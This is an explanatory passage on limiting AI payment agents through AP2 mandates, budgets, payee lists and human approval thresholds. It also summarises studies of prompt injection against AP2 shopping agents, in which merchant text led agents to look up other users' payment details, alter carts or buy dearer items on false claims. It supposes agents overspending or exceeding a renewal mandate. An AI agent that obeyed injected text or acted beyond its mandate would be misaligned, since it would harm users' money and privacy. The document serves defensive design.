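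Some relevant facts lie outside the transaction. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, point out that an agent can hold a valid mandate to buy shares while trading in them is halted. They propose constraints that require an outside party to sign a statement, for instance that the market is open. Their draft expired in November 2026.

### Keeping track of a recurring budget

AP2's recurring budget works like the refund desk's daily cap, so the company that checks each payment has to keep a running total of spending under the mandate.

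FARIGATE, a vendor of software that checks agents' payments, says in its documentation that it records AP2's budget and recurrence limits as evidence but does not yet enforce them. A user who signed a budget of $200 a month might reasonably assume that someone would stop the agent from spending more.

Splitting payments can also defeat a budget that each company enforces correctly. If a mandate allows two cards from different credential providers, and each provider counts only its own payments, an agent with a $200 budget can spend $400. The providers would have to share a total to prevent this.

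A one-off mandate also needs a record of its use, because an agent that uses a $200 mandate twice can spend $400. AP2 instructs agents not to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. But it also treats every agent as a potential attacker, so relying on the agent to obey would be unwise. The companies that check the mandate need to record each use too.

The units of a spending cap can also be unclear. AP2 gives the maximum for one payment in cents, but an example on the same page shows 100.50, and the example of a total budget shows 1000.00. If a developer writes 20000 to mean cents and the checking program reads it as dollars, a $200 budget becomes $20,000.

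### Renewing the hosting

For the renewal, a good mandate would name Harbour Hosting as the only merchant and payee, list the annual plan's product ID with a quantity of one, set a maximum of $200, and expire on Friday. The table compares this mandate with a $200 cap alone.

| What the agent tries to do | $200 cap per payment | Full mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Harbour $200 for the annual plan | Allows it | Allows it |
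| Pay another seller $150 for similar hosting | Allows it | Blocks it: wrong merchant |
| Pay a fraudster $190 | Allows it | Blocks it: wrong payee |
| Pay Harbour $195 for a different service | Allows it | Blocks it, if Harbour checks the product ID |
| Pay Harbour $200 twice | Allows it | Blocks the second, if someone records the first |
| Pay Harbour $210 after a price rise | Blocks it | Blocks it |

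Accepting the cheaper $150 quote would stay within the cap but exceed the agent's authority, because the company asked for a renewal. The company may also have reasons to stay with Harbour that the agent doesn't know, such as a contract or the work of moving its website. The agent should report the quote and let the company choose.

The cap treats the $190 payment to a fraudster the same as the $150 purchase, although the fraudulent payment costs more and brings nothing in return. The list of payees blocks that payment if the list is correct. But if the fraudster sent a convincing invoice before the user signed the mandate, the agent may have put the fraudster's details in the draft. The user would then have signed a mandate to pay the fraudster, and the payment would pass every check.

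A strict limit can also block a payment the company would want to make. If the price rises by $10 to $210, the company would very likely agree to it, but the agent cannot assume that, so someone has to approve the extra $10 by Friday.

General limits on a wallet fit the renewal less well. Suppose the company allows $50 a payment and $200 in any 24 hours. The agent can't pay the $200 bill in one payment, but a faulty agent could make four $50 payments every day. If nobody notices for a week, the loss could reach 7 × $200 = $1,400. A total budget of $200 for this task would limit the loss to $200, however long the fault lasted.

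### Manipulated shopping agents

A shopping agent must read product descriptions written by merchants, so the text of a description can influence the agent. When that text contains instructions, the attack is known as prompt injection. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested three kinds of manipulation on AP2 shopping agents in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. Their main results used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models, the default in AP2's sample agents.

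| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Success rate | Would a spending cap have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment details | 90% | No, because this step spends no money |
| Build a cart that differed from what the user was shown | 56% | It would have limited the loss |
| Choose a dearer product because of a false factual claim | 73.3% | It would have prevented the purchase only if the dearer product exceeded the cap |

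The lookup in the first row happens before there is a cart, so no mandate can restrict it either. In the second row, an honest party could detect the difference by checking the mandate's product IDs, but only if the user had listed the right products.

False claims are the hardest to stop. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most $150, and the agent finds suitable pairs at $90 and $140. A merchant falsely claims that the $90 pair is out of stock, so the agent buys the $140 pair. The shoes are real, the price is correct and the total is under the cap, but the user pays $50 more than they would have without the false claim. A cap of $100 would have blocked the purchase, but users often don't know the right price in advance, which may be why they asked an agent to look.

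Training a model to ignore instructions in merchants' text does not solve this, because a claim about stock is not an instruction. The third manipulation worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, and on Google's consumer assistant. But it worked only 1.2 percent of the time on another company's model, so models can evidently learn to resist it. Neither price nor general ability predicted which models resisted it, so a buyer can't easily tell which model is safe.

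The researchers also built a defence that compares the cart with the listing the agent saw and stops the agent from looking up another user's details. In their tests, this blocked the first two manipulations without blocking any honest purchases. For the third, it can only flag spending the user has not authorized and ask for confirmation. A stated budget is useful because the software can use it to decide when to ask.

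AP2's own security document states that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol relies on constraints to limit the damage. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for users who are present sets no constraints, and that an empty list of constraints produces no violations. The omission is partly justified because the user approves the final cart, but a developer who starts from that sample and forgets to add constraints gets no automatic cap from the mandates.

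These experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. An earlier test of AP2, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), made a similar point with only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight, but on a system they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment to test.

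### 136.7 million payments on Base

Real payments by agents could in principle show what normal activity looks like, and so where to set a cap. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, a public blockchain, over the 280 days ending on 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

They then traced where the money came from and where it went.

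| Type of payment | Share of payments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: to the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 29.0 million |
| Internal: between linked wallets, but not in a fully closed group | 63.78% | 87.2 million |
| Unattributed: to a wallet outside any group they could identify | 15.02% | 20.5 million |

The fictitious payments made up 54 percent of the value. Of the remaining $20.3 million, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a named service. They conclude that the number of payments doesn't measure how widely people have adopted the system, because an operator can produce millions of payments almost for free. Facilitators pay the blockchain fees, which came to about $356,000 for the whole period, or a quarter of a cent per payment.

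The usual signs of suspicious activity don't help much with agents' payments. Paying a tenth of a cent 5,000 times a day at regular intervals would look very odd for a person, but it is how an honest agent buys data from a service that charges per request. Companies also fund many agents' wallets from one account, just as someone inflating the figures might. Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on whether the money left the group of linked wallets. Even money that stays within the group does not prove deception, since internal payments may just be a platform's bookkeeping.

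Inferring intent from these totals would be harder still. The same 5,000 payments, totaling $5, could come from an agent doing useful research, a faulty loop that keeps buying the same page, or an operator paying itself, and a cap of $5 a day would allow all three.

Even the payment totals depend on the counting method. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base worth $639,049, while *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 432,913 worth $130,171 through a single settlement program. Most of the value in the second count came from transfers that cycled money back to its source on a single day. An operator who based caps on "typical" agent behaviour would get very different figures from these two data sets.

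### Asking a person first

A company can let its agents make small payments on their own and require a person to approve larger ones. Fireblocks supports this by sending requests above a chosen amount to an approver's phone. The approver can consider information that isn't part of any cap, such as whether the company has heard of the recipient.

The threshold has to be high enough that people still read the requests. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 payments a day, and one fraudulent $600 payment occurs each week. The table uses invented but plausible figures for how many payments exceed each amount, and assumes a careful check takes one minute.

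| Approval needed above | Requests a day | Time needed a day | Requests for each fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2,800 |
| $100 | 60 | 1 hour | 420 |
| $500 | 5 | 5 minutes | 35 |

An attentive approver would catch the fraud at all three thresholds. At $20, however, the approver has to check about 2,800 requests a week, nearly all of them genuine, and will probably start approving them by habit. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, even though far more was at stake than a $600 payment. A threshold of $500 leaves time for a proper check, but a fraudster can avoid that check by asking for $490.

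A running total deals with part of this problem. The company could require approval once an agent has spent $200 since its last approval, much as European contactless rules require a PIN after several small payments. An agent that split $490 into ten payments would still trigger a request for approval. The total could exclude payments to suppliers the company has already approved, so that honest purchases don't cause constant interruptions.

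Companies with regular suppliers may do better to require approval for new recipients than for payments above a threshold. Harbour would need approval only once, while the cheaper seller and the fraudster would both trigger a request whatever the amount. The rule suits a shopping agent less well, because many of the shops it buys from may be new to it.

The request also has to give the approver enough information to decide, which "$190 to wallet 0x8f3a" does not. It should show the original instruction, the seller, whether the company has paid that seller before, and how the price compares with last year's. Ordinary program code, rather than the agent, should assemble these facts from company records, because a manipulated agent might describe a fraudster as the usual supplier. Even a full request may not expose a false claim about stock unless it also shows the cheaper product that the agent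 rejected.

The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Cancelling the Harbour payment could take the company's website offline on Friday. But paying by default would let a fraudster succeed by sending the request late on a holiday weekend, and a blockchain payment cannot be reversed. The company could reasonably approve the payment in advance if the supplier is known and the bill is close to last year's.
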